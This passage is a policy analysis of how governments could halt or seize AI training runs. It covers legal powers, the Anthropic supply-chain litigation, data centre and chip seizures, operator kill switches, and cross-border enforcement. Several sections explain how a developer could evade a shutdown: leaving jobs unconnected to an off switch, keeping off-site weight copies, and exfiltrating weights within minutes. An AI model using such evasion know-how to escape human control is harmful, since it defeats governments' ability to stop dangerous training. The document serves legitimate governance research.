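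The shutdown was also fast because Anthropic was willing to obey. The company publicly called the order disproportionate but complied within hours. Its managers and offices were in the United States, where prosecutors could reach them. Investors valued it at over $900 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Defying the government could have harmed it far more than losing two products for a few weeks. A secret developer would have less to lose by ignoring a letter, and officials would have to find it before they could send one. A letter would also have failed if Anthropic had already published the weights.

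The case is strong evidence, though, that distance and scale need not slow a shutdown when the company complies. One instruction from headquarters cut off customers on every continent, and nobody had to enter a building. A government would need only a law that allowed it to order a company to end a training run at its own data centre, and that order would be simpler to carry out than this shutdown, since it would affect one job and perhaps a few dozen engineers.

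### Other powers a government might use

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the US president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and block transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used the Act to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so it may cover remote access better than export rules do. But the Act does not allow controls on "informational materials" such as books and films, and a chatbot's answers might count as informational materials.

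In 2020 President Trump used the 1977 Act to order a ban on TikTok, a video app with a Chinese owner, but federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions, partly because of that exception. In 2024 Congress passed a law aimed at TikTok, requiring its owner to sell it or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A training run is less like a book or a film than TikTok's videos are, so the exception might not protect it. The government would still have to find a foreign interest in the run. That would be easy at the third example site, which has a Chinese owner, but an American company training a model in the United States might have no foreign partner.

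The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and make companies put defence orders ahead of other work. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is the opposite of a shutdown, but a president might also try to use the Act to stop a training run, by reserving all of a site's chips for defence work. This would stretch the purpose of a law meant to secure supplies, and judges might reject it.

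The Act has been more useful for gathering information. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a future president could bring back the requirement to help find large runs. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

The European Union has a more explicit power over finished models. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks. The Commission can first demand documents, test the model and discuss voluntary commitments with the developer. If the developer ignores a demand to withdraw the model, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These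 enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They cover foreign companies that offer models in the EU, so the Commission could make Anthropic withdraw a model there, but customers elsewhere could still use it.

The AI Act has stricter rules for the most powerful models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is one of them. But it does not cover systems solely for military use, or research and development before a model's release. A company could therefore finish a very large training run in Europe before the Commission had any power to order a withdrawal.

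| Power | Clearest use against AI | Main obstacle to stopping a training run |
|---|---|---|
| US "is informed" letter | Stopping the transfer of weights to foreigners | Training a model at home is not an export |
| US emergency economic powers | Blocking services or deals that involve foreigners | A domestic run may involve no foreign interest |
| US Defense Production Act | Demanding reports, or putting defence work first | Congress meant it to secure supplies |
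| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Withdrawing a model from the European market | It excludes development before release |

All four would be weak grounds for an order to stop training. A government trying to enforce a ban at the first example site would be much safer relying on a new statute that prohibited large training runs and named the official who could halt them.

### How judges review security orders

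A company can challenge even a well-drafted order in court, where the government will probably argue that judges should not second-guess it on national security. Two courts recently disagreed about how far to accept that argument in a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to give in. At 3:47 that afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The department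 relied on two statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. They first claimed that Anthropic could secretly access its models inside military systems, but later conceded that it could not. Their remaining argument was that they could not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin also noted that Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act days earlier, which would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

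Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. She found that it had also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, because it gave the company no chance to respond beforehand and had not shown that the matter was too urgent to allow one. She also held that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the statute and that his decision was arbitrary. The government was expected to fight the ruling (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

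The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the government in the other case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within his authority, because balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the decision.

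On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling would let the Pentagon punish companies for refusing its demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

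The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they first appear because the courts considered different measures. Lin considered a wider set, including Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The appeals court considered a narrower decision about what the military buys, where judges usually give officials a lot of freedom. Neither designation shut anything down, and the Justice Department told the California court that defence contractors could still use Claude for their other work, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports. Closing a data centre would harm its owner much more than losing a customer would, so judges might examine the government's reasons more closely.

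Lutnick's June letter had some of the weaknesses that Lin criticised. It gave no reasons and singled out one company already in dispute with the government. The exemption for export controls would probably have protected the letter from the claim that it was arbitrary, but not from claims under the First and Fifth Amendments. An agency enforcing a ban could reduce these risks by recording its evidence before it acted and applying the same limit to every developer. It might not have to hold a hearing first, because American courts sometimes allow the government to act at once in a real emergency and hear the company soon afterwards. If a banned run had only a few hours left, the agency would have a good argument for stopping the chips that day and holding the hearing later in the week.

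## Seizing a data centre and its hardware

If an operator ignores an order to stop, the government has to take physical control of the site. Even at the first example site, American officers need one legal ground to enter and another to keep what they find.

### Legal routes into the building

Officers usually enter a data centre under a search warrant. Under US federal rules, a judge can issue one, by telephone if necessary, when officers show probable cause to believe that a building contains evidence of a crime or property used to commit one. Officers can get a warrant very quickly because the owner has no chance to object beforehand. Without a ban, however, the warrant would have to rest on some other offence, such as illegally exporting model weights.

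A warrant gives the government possession of the property but not ownership, and the owner can ask the court to return it. To keep the chips, prosecutors need forfeiture, the legal process for taking ownership of property linked to an offence. Criminal forfeiture follows a conviction. In civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself and only has to show that the property was more likely than not linked to a crime. The Constitution forbids forfeitures grossly disproportionate to the offence, so a court might refuse to order the forfeiture of $1.6 billion of chips for filing a report late.

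Innocent owners can also defend their share. Operators often borrow to buy their hardware, and Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a guide for investors from a law firm that seeks their business, notes that some lenders accept the chips as collateral. A bank that knew nothing about a banned run could therefore claim part of the equipment.

In a war or other emergency, a government may be able to requisition property without alleging a crime. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 explicitly allows the government to make emergency regulations for requisitioning, confiscating or destroying property, with or without compensation. The regulations lapse after 30 days unless the government makes new ones. In 2025 the Netherlands used a 1952 emergency law to take powers over decisions at the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia.

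American requisition powers fit a shutdown less well. The Military Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant that refuses an order for military goods, which would suit a government that wanted to keep the chips running. The Communications Act of 1934 comes closer, because it lets the president close a "facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment during a war or the threat of one. But Congress wrote that provision with telephones and telegraphs in mind, and a court might not apply it to a data centre.

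Finally, the government can buy the site against the owner's will. Under a 1931 American law, it owns the land as soon as it files a declaration and deposits the estimated price with a court, and the parties can argue about the price later. Congress must first authorise the purchase and provide the money.

### The steel mills case

A president who seizes property without the support of Congress risks having to give it back. In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike, so President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The mills' daily operations changed little, because Sawyer told the steel companies' presidents to keep running them on the government's behalf.

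The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Congress had considered a similar power in 1947 and decided against it. The government returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for about seven weeks.

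Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has since become more influential than Black's. He wrote that a president's authority is strongest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. If Congress passed an AI ban but deliberately left out a power to seize data centres, a president who seized one anyway would be acting with the weakest authority, as Truman was.

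The government still held the mills for nearly all of the 55 days between Truman's order and the Court's ruling, because an appeals court had suspended an earlier ruling against it. A seizure can therefore interrupt a training run even if judges later overturn it, but it would not prevent the owner from starting again afterwards.

### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Whether a shutdown counts as a taking may depend on whether the government takes possession. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and in *Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court made it compensate one of the owners. In 1942 it had closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war, but in *Central Eureka* (1958) the Court held that it owed the owners nothing, partly because it had never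 taken possession of the mines. On that reasoning, ordering a data centre to switch off its chips could cost taxpayers much less than occupying the building.

The government may also owe no compensation when it destroys property to keep it from an enemy. In 1941 the US Army blew up oil depots in Manila as Japanese forces approached, and the Supreme Court later refused to compensate the owners. Officials might compare a dangerous data centre to those depots, but they would have to show a similarly immediate threat. The government normally owes no compensation for forfeited property either.

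Foreign owners may also have a claim under an investment treaty, which lets them take a government to international arbitration instead of relying on its courts. Quinn Emanuel counts at least 2,608 investment agreements in force. Most promise compensation for expropriation, and investors argue that this also covers indirect measures, such as arbitrarily revoking a permit a project depends on. A security measure that is proportionate and applies to everyone is easier to defend than one that singles out foreign companies.

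Arbitrators usually award money rather than order a government to reopen a site, so a claim would not stop a shutdown, but it could deter a smaller country from attempting one. Quinn Emanuel mentions a 500-megawatt data centre that xAI plans in Saudi Arabia, which would be about ten times the size of an example site.

Protection under investment treaties varies with the owner's nationality. China and Malaysia signed an investment treaty in 1988, so the Chinese owner of the third example site might have a claim against Malaysia. The United States has no such treaty with Malaysia, and the American owner of the second site would have to claim through a subsidiary in a country that does. At the first site, an American owner could not use a treaty against its own government. Countries that joined a ban could agree among themselves that enforcing it does not count as expropriation.

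### Megaupload and the files nobody wanted to store

The longest-running dispute over seized servers began in January 2012, when US prosecutors charged the file-sharing company Megaupload with copyright crimes and shut down its service. Megaupload leased its servers from suppliers including Carpathia Hosting, whose *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* says Carpathia was storing 1,103 of them, containing 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) of data.

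Agents searched the servers and copied the files they wanted. By 27 January they had told the court that they were finished and that Carpathia had its machines back and might start deleting the contents within a week. Prosecutors did not want to take the servers because they already had their evidence, according to the news site Firstpost.

Carpathia then had to look after 1,103 machines for a customer who could no longer pay. It put the cost at $9,000 a day, according to Computerwoche's *Will Megaupload's 28 petabytes of data be deleted?*, and asked the court for relief in March 2012. Megaupload offered to buy the servers, partly to look for evidence that might help its defence. Prosecutors objected because people might download the pirated films again. Kyle Goodwin, a customer who had kept business files on the service, asked the court to help lawful users recover their data. The MPAA,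 which represents the film studios, told the court that its members did not mind if Carpathia switched the servers off and stored them with the contents intact.

The problem remained unresolved for years. By 2014 Goodwin had asked six times for his files without getting them back, and the Dutch company Leaseweb had wiped the hundreds of Megaupload servers it hosted, according to TorrentFreak (2014), a news site about file sharing. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Renewed Motion for Protective Order* (2015), Carpathia Hosting was still asking the court to relieve it of the expense. At $9,000 a day, three years of storage would have cost almost $10 million. By 2017 some of the drives were failing, and TorrentFreak (2017) reported that the court had approved a data recovery firm to restore them.

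A government closing an AI data centre would face the same questions about other people's files, and should decide who pays for storage before it enters the site. The agents at Carpathia could copy the evidence and leave because Megaupload's servers were ordinary computers that mattered because of the files on them. That would not be enough at an AI data centre, where the chips could be used for another banned run even after every file was erased.

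### CyberBunker

German police seized and removed hundreds of servers when they raided CyberBunker in September 2019, after an investigation of nearly five years. The company ran a data centre in a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach and rented servers to customers including operators of online drug markets. More than 600 officers took part in the operation, and police arrested suspects at a local restaurant, away from their computers.

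In December 2021 a court in Trier convicted eight people of involvement in a criminal organisation and sentenced the leader to five years and nine months in prison. It acquitted them of helping customers commit about 249,000 crimes, because prosecutors had not proved that they knew about the individual offences. Germany's highest criminal court largely upheld the verdict in 2023.

A company that rents out AI chips could use the same defence and say it did not know what its customers were training. Prosecutors would have an easier case if the law made the operator itself responsible for declaring its chips and reporting large jobs, as MIRI's draft would.

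### Seizures of AI chips

American agents have also seized AI chips, though far fewer than a large data centre holds. In December 2025 prosecutors announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into smuggling to China. The headline of the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* refers to more than $50 million in seized chips, but the text refers to "Nvidia technologies and cash", so the chips alone may have been worth less. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company had pleaded guilty. He and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

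According to The Wire China, one of Hsu's orders was for 2,400 chips at a total price of $55.6 million, or about $23,000 each. At that price, $50 million would buy fewer than 2,200 chips, about 4 per cent of the number at an example site.

Fox (2025), a Commerce Department agent, describes one of these seizures under oath in *Criminal Complaint*. Fox says agents learned in May 2025 of pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later they visited with an undercover officer and saw people replacing the Nvidia labels with those of an apparently fake company. The department detained the chips, moved them to a government-controlled warehouse and sent a notice to a man who said he was the owner's lawyer.

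The buyers thought the undercover officer had stolen the chips, and one of them offered $1 million to get the chips back. They sent six people to inspect the chips before paying. When the buyers learned that the government had the chips, according to Fox, they prepared a false story about the customer to persuade officials to release them. These are allegations, but they suggest that seized AI chips need well-guarded storage and officials who check the paperwork.

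US prosecutors have sought forfeiture to keep seized chips permanently. In November 2025 they charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) says the government will seek forfeiture of 50 H200 chips on the ground that the defendants intended to export them illegally. Another 400 chips, older A100s, had already reached China.

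Later cases have involved more hardware, much of it already abroad. In October 2026 an FBI investigation led to the arrest of Greg Lui, a Californian accused of smuggling servers worth over $300 million to China (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). In another case, the department alleges that smugglers diverted about $510 million of servers to China within a few weeks in 2025, then set out thousands of dummy servers to fool the manufacturer's inspectors.

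The chips that agents seized in New Jersey were still on pallets. Chips in a working data centre are easier to find but much harder to remove, because they are wired into a building that other people may be using.

### Stopping the machines

Officers entering a data centre would have to work in a careful order, because an early mistake could destroy evidence or let someone send the model weights elsewhere.

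Officers securing the site would need to control the people who run it as well as the entrances. Engineers can often operate the machines from home, so officers would need to take over the administrators' accounts as they entered. Similarly, when the FBI arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the drug market Silk Road, in a San Francisco library in 2013, agents grabbed his laptop while he was still logged in. At a data centre, officers would also want the electricians and cooling engineers to stay and help.

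They should then cut the site's connections to the outside world, before or at the same time as they stop the jobs. Training uses the network inside the building, so the run would continue, but nobody could send its results out. A delay of minutes could be too long. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which someone could copy in under three minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. A copy that included the working data needed to resume training smoothly might be eight times larger and take about 21 minutes.

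If the operator helps, an engineer can stop the run simply by cancelling the job in the scheduler, the software that assigns work to the chips. This leaves the logs and saved weights intact. Without that help, officers might have to switch off the power. If the electricity company cuts off the site, batteries take over at once and diesel generators usually start within a minute. Many data centres store enough fuel for a day or more, which is long enough for an example site to pass MIRI's limit. Officers would have to disable the backup supply as well, or open the switches inside the building that feed the servers.

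A sudden loss of power erases the chips' memory and can lock encrypted disks. If there is time, investigators should copy the job logs, the training code and the latest weights before cutting the power, with an independent expert present. If the training run is close to a dangerous limit, they may have to cut the power sooner and lose some evidence.

A seizure can also affect the data centre's other customers, known as tenants. Officers could isolate the part of the building that the suspect uses and leave the rest running, if they can tell which machines belong to whom. If the whole site has to close, tenants need a supervised way to retrieve their data. Otherwise, they might wait as long as Goodwin did. Hospitals or emergency services that use the site may need another provider before anyone turns off their servers.

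Cutting the power to a data centre stops training but leaves intact any copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere, so a developer that saves its work off-site every hour would lose at most an hour of training. Officials can order the company to list and surrender its copies, and prosecute anyone who lies about them.

### The operator's own off switch

A cooperative company can stop its models much faster than police can. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published safety measures for models in research, internal use and public release. They include a way to halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this. The company designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if it goes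 down itself.

In 35 seconds, the chips at an example site would perform about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a thousandth of MIRI's limit. If every operator had such a switch and used it when told to, the time needed to get an order would matter far more than the time needed to carry it out.

However, the 35-second figure is narrower than "any training run". OpenAI says the system connects every research job in which a model generates output, including jobs that produce training material. In the first and often longest stage of training, a model learns from existing text and need not generate anything, so the figure may not apply there. OpenAI also decides when to use the switch.

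A law could require operators to build a switch that can shut down all training, and could authorise an official to order its use. But the switch would only stop jobs that the operator had connected to it. Someone who wanted to run a banned job could leave it unconnected, and officers would then have to find the machines and enter the building.

### Removing the chips or leaving them switched off

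Once the machines are off, the government must decide whether to remove them. None of the earlier seizures was on the scale of an AI data centre. The table assumes that each server has eight chips and that the planned Saudi site would use the same amount of power per chip as an example site.

| Case | Number of servers | Approximate value of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Megaupload servers at Carpathia, 2012 | 1,103 | None |
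| CyberBunker, 2019 | Hundreds | None |
| Operation Gatekeeper, 2025 | Equivalent of 270 at most | Up to $50 million |
| Example site, 50 megawatts | 6,250 | $1.6 billion |
| Planned site in Saudi Arabia, 500 megawatts | 62,500 | $16 billion |

An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers at an example site would weigh around 800 tonnes and fill at least 40 lorries. If a team of four took an hour to disconnect and pack each server, 50 teams would need about 16 working days. At Carpathia's rate of roughly $8 a day per server, storing them all would cost about $19 million a year, though bulky AI servers would probably cost more.

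Removing the hardware is the surest way to prevent a restart, but it requires a stronger legal basis, and the government would probably have to compensate the owner unless an offence justified forfeiture. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a long court case could leave the government storing hardware worth little while the owner claims its original price.

In a supervised power-down, the chips stay in place and the owner keeps them. Officials disconnect the power and network, seal the equipment and leave guards or cameras. The film studios accepted a similar arrangement for Megaupload's servers. A power-down could take a day instead of weeks, and a court could reverse it without much damage. Inspectors would need to check serial numbers and test some machines, because a smuggler who can fill a warehouse with dummy servers could also put them in a sealed hall.

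The owner loses less from a power-down than from a seizure, but the difference shrinks with time. At a rent of $2 an hour for each chip, an example site would lose about $876 million in a year, and after two years the lost rent would exceed the price of the chips. A judge might then see little difference between a power-down and a seizure.

Officials could also take only the high-speed switches and cables that connect the servers, which would be much less work than moving 800 tonnes of equipment. Each server could still run existing models for customers, but one with eight H100s would need about ten years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own. Inspectors would have to keep visiting, because an operator could buy replacement switches or try to train over slower connections.

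A supervised power-down seems the better choice for a first violation by a company that cooperates, with the switches removed if the owner needs to keep serving customers. Taking the chips makes more sense when an operator has already restarted a banned run or the government cannot rely on its guards to stay.

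## Making a court order count in another country

American officers can seize the first example site, but they have no right to enter the second or third, which are in Malaysia. To get something done abroad, a court can order a person within its power to act there, and punish that person at home for refusing. Or it can ask a foreign court or government to act on its behalf. The first option is usually quicker, but it depends on the person having something to lose in the court's own country. The second can get local police sent to the data centre, but only if the foreign state agrees.

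### A worldwide order against Google

The best-known worldwide injunction of the internet era began with a dispute over computer hardware. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused its distributor, Datalink, of relabelling Equustek's products and using its trade secrets to make a rival product. Datalink ignored several court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Equustek then turned to Google, because Datalink's business could not survive without appearing in Google's search results. Google removed 345 pages from its Canadian results, but Datalink moved its material to new pages.

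In June 2014 a judge ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. Google appealed, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against it by seven votes to two in *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017). The judge had power over Google because the company did business in British Columbia, including selling advertising. The majority held that a court with such power over a person "can grant an injunction enjoining that person's conduct anywhere in the world" where the order would otherwise be ineffective.

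Two parts of the reasoning would help a judge trying to stop a training run. First, Google had done nothing wrong and was not a party to Equustek's lawsuit, but the majority held that a court can bind an outsider whose services make the harm possible. A cloud company that unknowingly rents chips to an illegal developer is in a similar position. Second, Google had to act only in the place from which it controlled its search engine.

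Google then asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to block enforcement of the order in the United States, and Equustek did not defend the case. Judge Edward Davila ruled for Google in *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017) because American law protects internet companies from liability for other people's content. Google took this ruling back to British Columbia, but the court there refused to change its order. According to a summary of the case, *Google Inc v Equustek Solutions Inc*, the Canadian judge reasoned that Davila had only prevented enforcement in American courts. Equustek had never needed those courts, since a Canadian judge could punish Google in Canada, and Google had been complying all along.

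An operator would resist a shutdown harder than Google resisted this order. Google admitted that removing the websites was easy and did not claim it would cost much, whereas an example data centre would lose about $2.4 million in rent each day it stood idle.

### Brazil, X and Starlink

Elon Musk's social media platform X tried and failed to escape a Brazilian court's reach. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court had ordered X to block accounts, mostly those of far-right activists. X resisted, and its fines grew. In August 2024 it withdrew its remaining staff from Brazil, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Brazilian law requires foreign companies to have a legal representative in the country who can receive court orders and act on them.

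Moraes had nobody left to arrest, so he targeted money and customers instead. He froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet provider owned by Musk's company SpaceX, to cover X's fines. On 30 August he suspended X throughout Brazil until it obeyed his orders, paid its fines and named a representative. The ruling by Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (2024) also set a fine of R$50,000 a day, about $9,000, for anyone who used technical tricks to get around the suspension.

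Starlink first told the telecommunications regulator that it would not block X, then gave in on 3 September. The company had more than 250,000 customers in Brazil. It also had 23 ground stations there, and the regulator could eventually have seized their equipment, according to ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order to block X*. Moraes transferred R$18.35 million from the frozen accounts to the government. Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian news site, reports that about R$11.07 million of this came from Starlink and R$7.28 million from X.

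X eventually met all of Moraes's demands. It blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid R$28.6 million in fines, after first sending the money to the wrong government account, as JURIST's *Brazil supreme court rules fine must reach correct account* (2024) reports. He lifted the suspension on 8 October, after 39 days. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension* thought X gave in because Brazil was its third-largest market.

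Taking Starlink's money was the most doubtful step. In the words of Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Supreme Court Decision Lifting Blocking of Starlink and X Accounts*, Moraes treated X and Starlink as a "de facto economic group". They had different shareholders, and many courts would have treated them as legally separate. But Moraes could have closed the Brazilian market to X without taking Starlink's money.

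A country with many customers but no large data centres could copy this method by barring an AI developer from its market until the developer stopped a training run abroad. The developer might prefer to finish the run first and then try to regain access.

Moraes has had more difficulty with companies that stayed in the United States. In February 2025 the video platform Rumble and Trump Media, which runs President Trump's social network, asked a Florida court to block his orders against them. Fox News reports that Judge Mary Scriven found the companies did not have to obey the orders because Brazil had not delivered them through the channels required by the Hague Convention, a treaty on sending legal documents abroad. She refused a restraining order because nobody had tried to enforce the orders in the United States, according to Digital Policy Alert's *US District Court denied Temporary Restraining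 Order*. Brazil asked to join the case and have it dismissed. In *Trump Media & Technology Group Corp. v. De Moraes* (2026), Scriven's court, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, let Brazil join.

### The whaling company that never came to court

Kyodo Senpaku, a Japanese whaling company, had no assets in Australia and ignored an Australian injunction for years. Humane Society International, an animal welfare group, sued it in 2004 for killing whales in the Australian Whale Sanctuary, which includes waters off the part of Antarctica that Australia claims. Only four other countries recognise the claim, and Japan regards those waters as the high seas.

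Just delivering the papers took more than two years. Judge James Allsop at first refused to let the group send them to Japan, partly because he expected any order to be futile, but an appeal court overruled him. Japan's foreign ministry then declined to pass the papers on. When a lawyer took them to Kyodo's office in Tokyo, the staff tried to hand them back.

Allsop granted the injunction in January 2008. The group admitted that it had no practical way to enforce the order unless one of Kyodo's ships entered Australia. *Futility Arguments in Injunctions* (2010) explains that a court may refuse an order that is likely to be futile. But in the Federal Court of Australia's *Humane Society International Inc v Kyodo Senpaku Kaisha Ltd* (2008), Allsop reasoned that a company should not escape an injunction just because it is likely to disobey it. He also followed the appeal judges, who had said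 that such an order could educate the public and discourage others.

The whaling continued, and in November 2015 another judge fined Kyodo A$1 million for contempt, A$250,000 for each of four whaling seasons. The company did not appear, and nobody knew whether it had assets in Australia. The judge accepted that the group might still collect the money if a breakdown or medical emergency forced a whaling ship into Australian waters, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Humane Society International Inc v Kyodo Senpaku Kaisha Ltd* (2015). By then Japan had announced that it would return to the Antarctic and catch 333 minke whales a year, as Macau Daily Times' *Australian court fines Japanese company for contempt* reports.

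A case between the Australian and Japanese governments achieved slightly more. In 2014 the International Court of Justice agreed with Australia that Japan's research whaling broke the international whaling convention. Japan called off its next Antarctic hunt but resumed whaling there a year later under a new programme.

Google and X, which obeyed, had customers and income in the country whose court gave the order. Kyodo, which did not obey, had neither. The legal quality of the orders does not explain the difference, since the Australian judgments against Kyodo were careful, while Moraes's seizure of Starlink's money was open to serious objections. Staff in the country are useful to the court too, but a company can withdraw them quickly, as X did, while it cannot move its customers.

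### Why foreign courts will not enforce a ban

If a company has no assets or staff in the country where the order is made, the court needs help from the country where the data centre is. Courts commonly give such help with commercial debts. For example, a business that wins a $1 million judgment against a rival in a New York court can usually ask an English court to make the rival pay from its English assets. Courts are much less willing to enforce foreign criminal law, or other law through which a state exercises its public authority.

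In *The Antelope* (1825), Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court gave the classic statement of the rule that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". An American government ship had captured the *Antelope*, a slave ship carrying about 280 Africans, near Florida. Spain and Portugal claimed many of the captives on behalf of their owners. Because of the rule, Marshall held that an American court could not confiscate a foreign slave ship in peacetime, even if the ship's own country had banned the slave trade. As a result, some of the captives went back into slavery.

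In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), Britain's House of Lords applied the same principle to taxes. A British company had sold its electricity business in Delhi and was closing down in England, and India claimed tax on the profit. The Lords refused to let India collect alongside the other creditors, because that would have extended its sovereign power into England. Australia's High Court went further in 1988, refusing to help Britain suppress *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoirs, because it held that Britain was asking an Australian court to protect the interests of the British security service. An American order to close a Malaysian data centre for public safety would probably meet the same objection.

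A private plaintiff's injunction might avoid that objection and still fail. Judges have traditionally enforced foreign orders only if they required payment of a fixed sum, since an injunction may need continuing supervision. In 2006 the Supreme Court of Canada said this should change, in a case between an American company, Pro Swing, and an Ontario seller of golf clubs. But it refused by four votes to three to enforce Pro Swing's American orders, because the terms were unclear and one order punished contempt, which the majority considered too close to criminal law.

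The best argument for an exception comes from a 2007 English case, in which appeal judges let Iran sue a London gallery for ancient objects. They decided that Iran was suing as an owner, which avoids the rule. They added that they would have heard the case anyway, because states had agreed on the need to protect one another's heritage. A Malaysian judge could apply the same reasoning to preventing an AI catastrophe if Malaysia had signed a treaty on it, but doing so without a treaty would be a bold step.

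Members of the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention enforce one another's judgments, but only in civil and commercial matters. The convention expressly excludes law enforcement, so a government could not use it to enforce the ban abroad. It also excludes interim measures, so even a private plaintiff could not use it for an emergency order against a training run.

### How mutual legal assistance works

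Governments get around the rule against enforcing foreign criminal law by asking each other for help directly. In mutual legal assistance, a state searches or seizes property under its own law at another state's request. The United States has had a treaty for this with Malaysia since 2009.

American prosecutors would write a request describing the crime, the evidence and the help they wanted. The Justice Department would check the request and send it to Malaysia's Attorney General. If the Attorney General approved it, Malaysian lawyers would ask a local judge for a warrant, and Malaysian police would carry it out. The owner might then challenge the seizure in a Malaysian court. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States itself took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests.

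Treaties let a state refuse another state's request for several reasons, including its own security. The main obstacle for an AI ban is dual criminality, the requirement that the act be a crime in both states, though not necessarily under the same name. Malaysia generally insists on this, and it has no law against large training runs. If Congress banned them, Malaysia could still refuse an American request about the second or third example site.

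Prosecutors would have a better chance with an offence that both countries recognise, such as lying on customs forms. Since July 2025 Malaysia has also required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, so a request about smuggling them could succeed where one about training would not.

The process is for criminal investigations, so a plaintiff with a civil injunction cannot use it. Prosecutors could use it to stop a training run indirectly, because police who take servers as evidence also have to turn them off.

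### A yacht in Fiji and a coal ship in Indonesia

A country that is willing to help can enforce a foreign court order within weeks. The *Amadea*, a 106-metre yacht worth about $300 million, reached Fiji on 12 April 2022. American officials believed that it belonged to Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire under US sanctions, and a judge in Washington issued a seizure warrant on 13 April. Fijian prosecutors asked their High Court to register the warrant, and the authorities seized the yacht about three weeks after the judge issued it.

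The company that held the yacht appealed, arguing that the yacht's real owner was another Russian, who was not under US sanctions. Fiji's judges left that question to the American courts. On 7 June Fiji's Supreme Court allowed the yacht to leave, and it sailed for the United States the same day. An American court did not order its forfeiture until March 2025. In the meantime the US government was spending more than $600,000 a month to maintain it.

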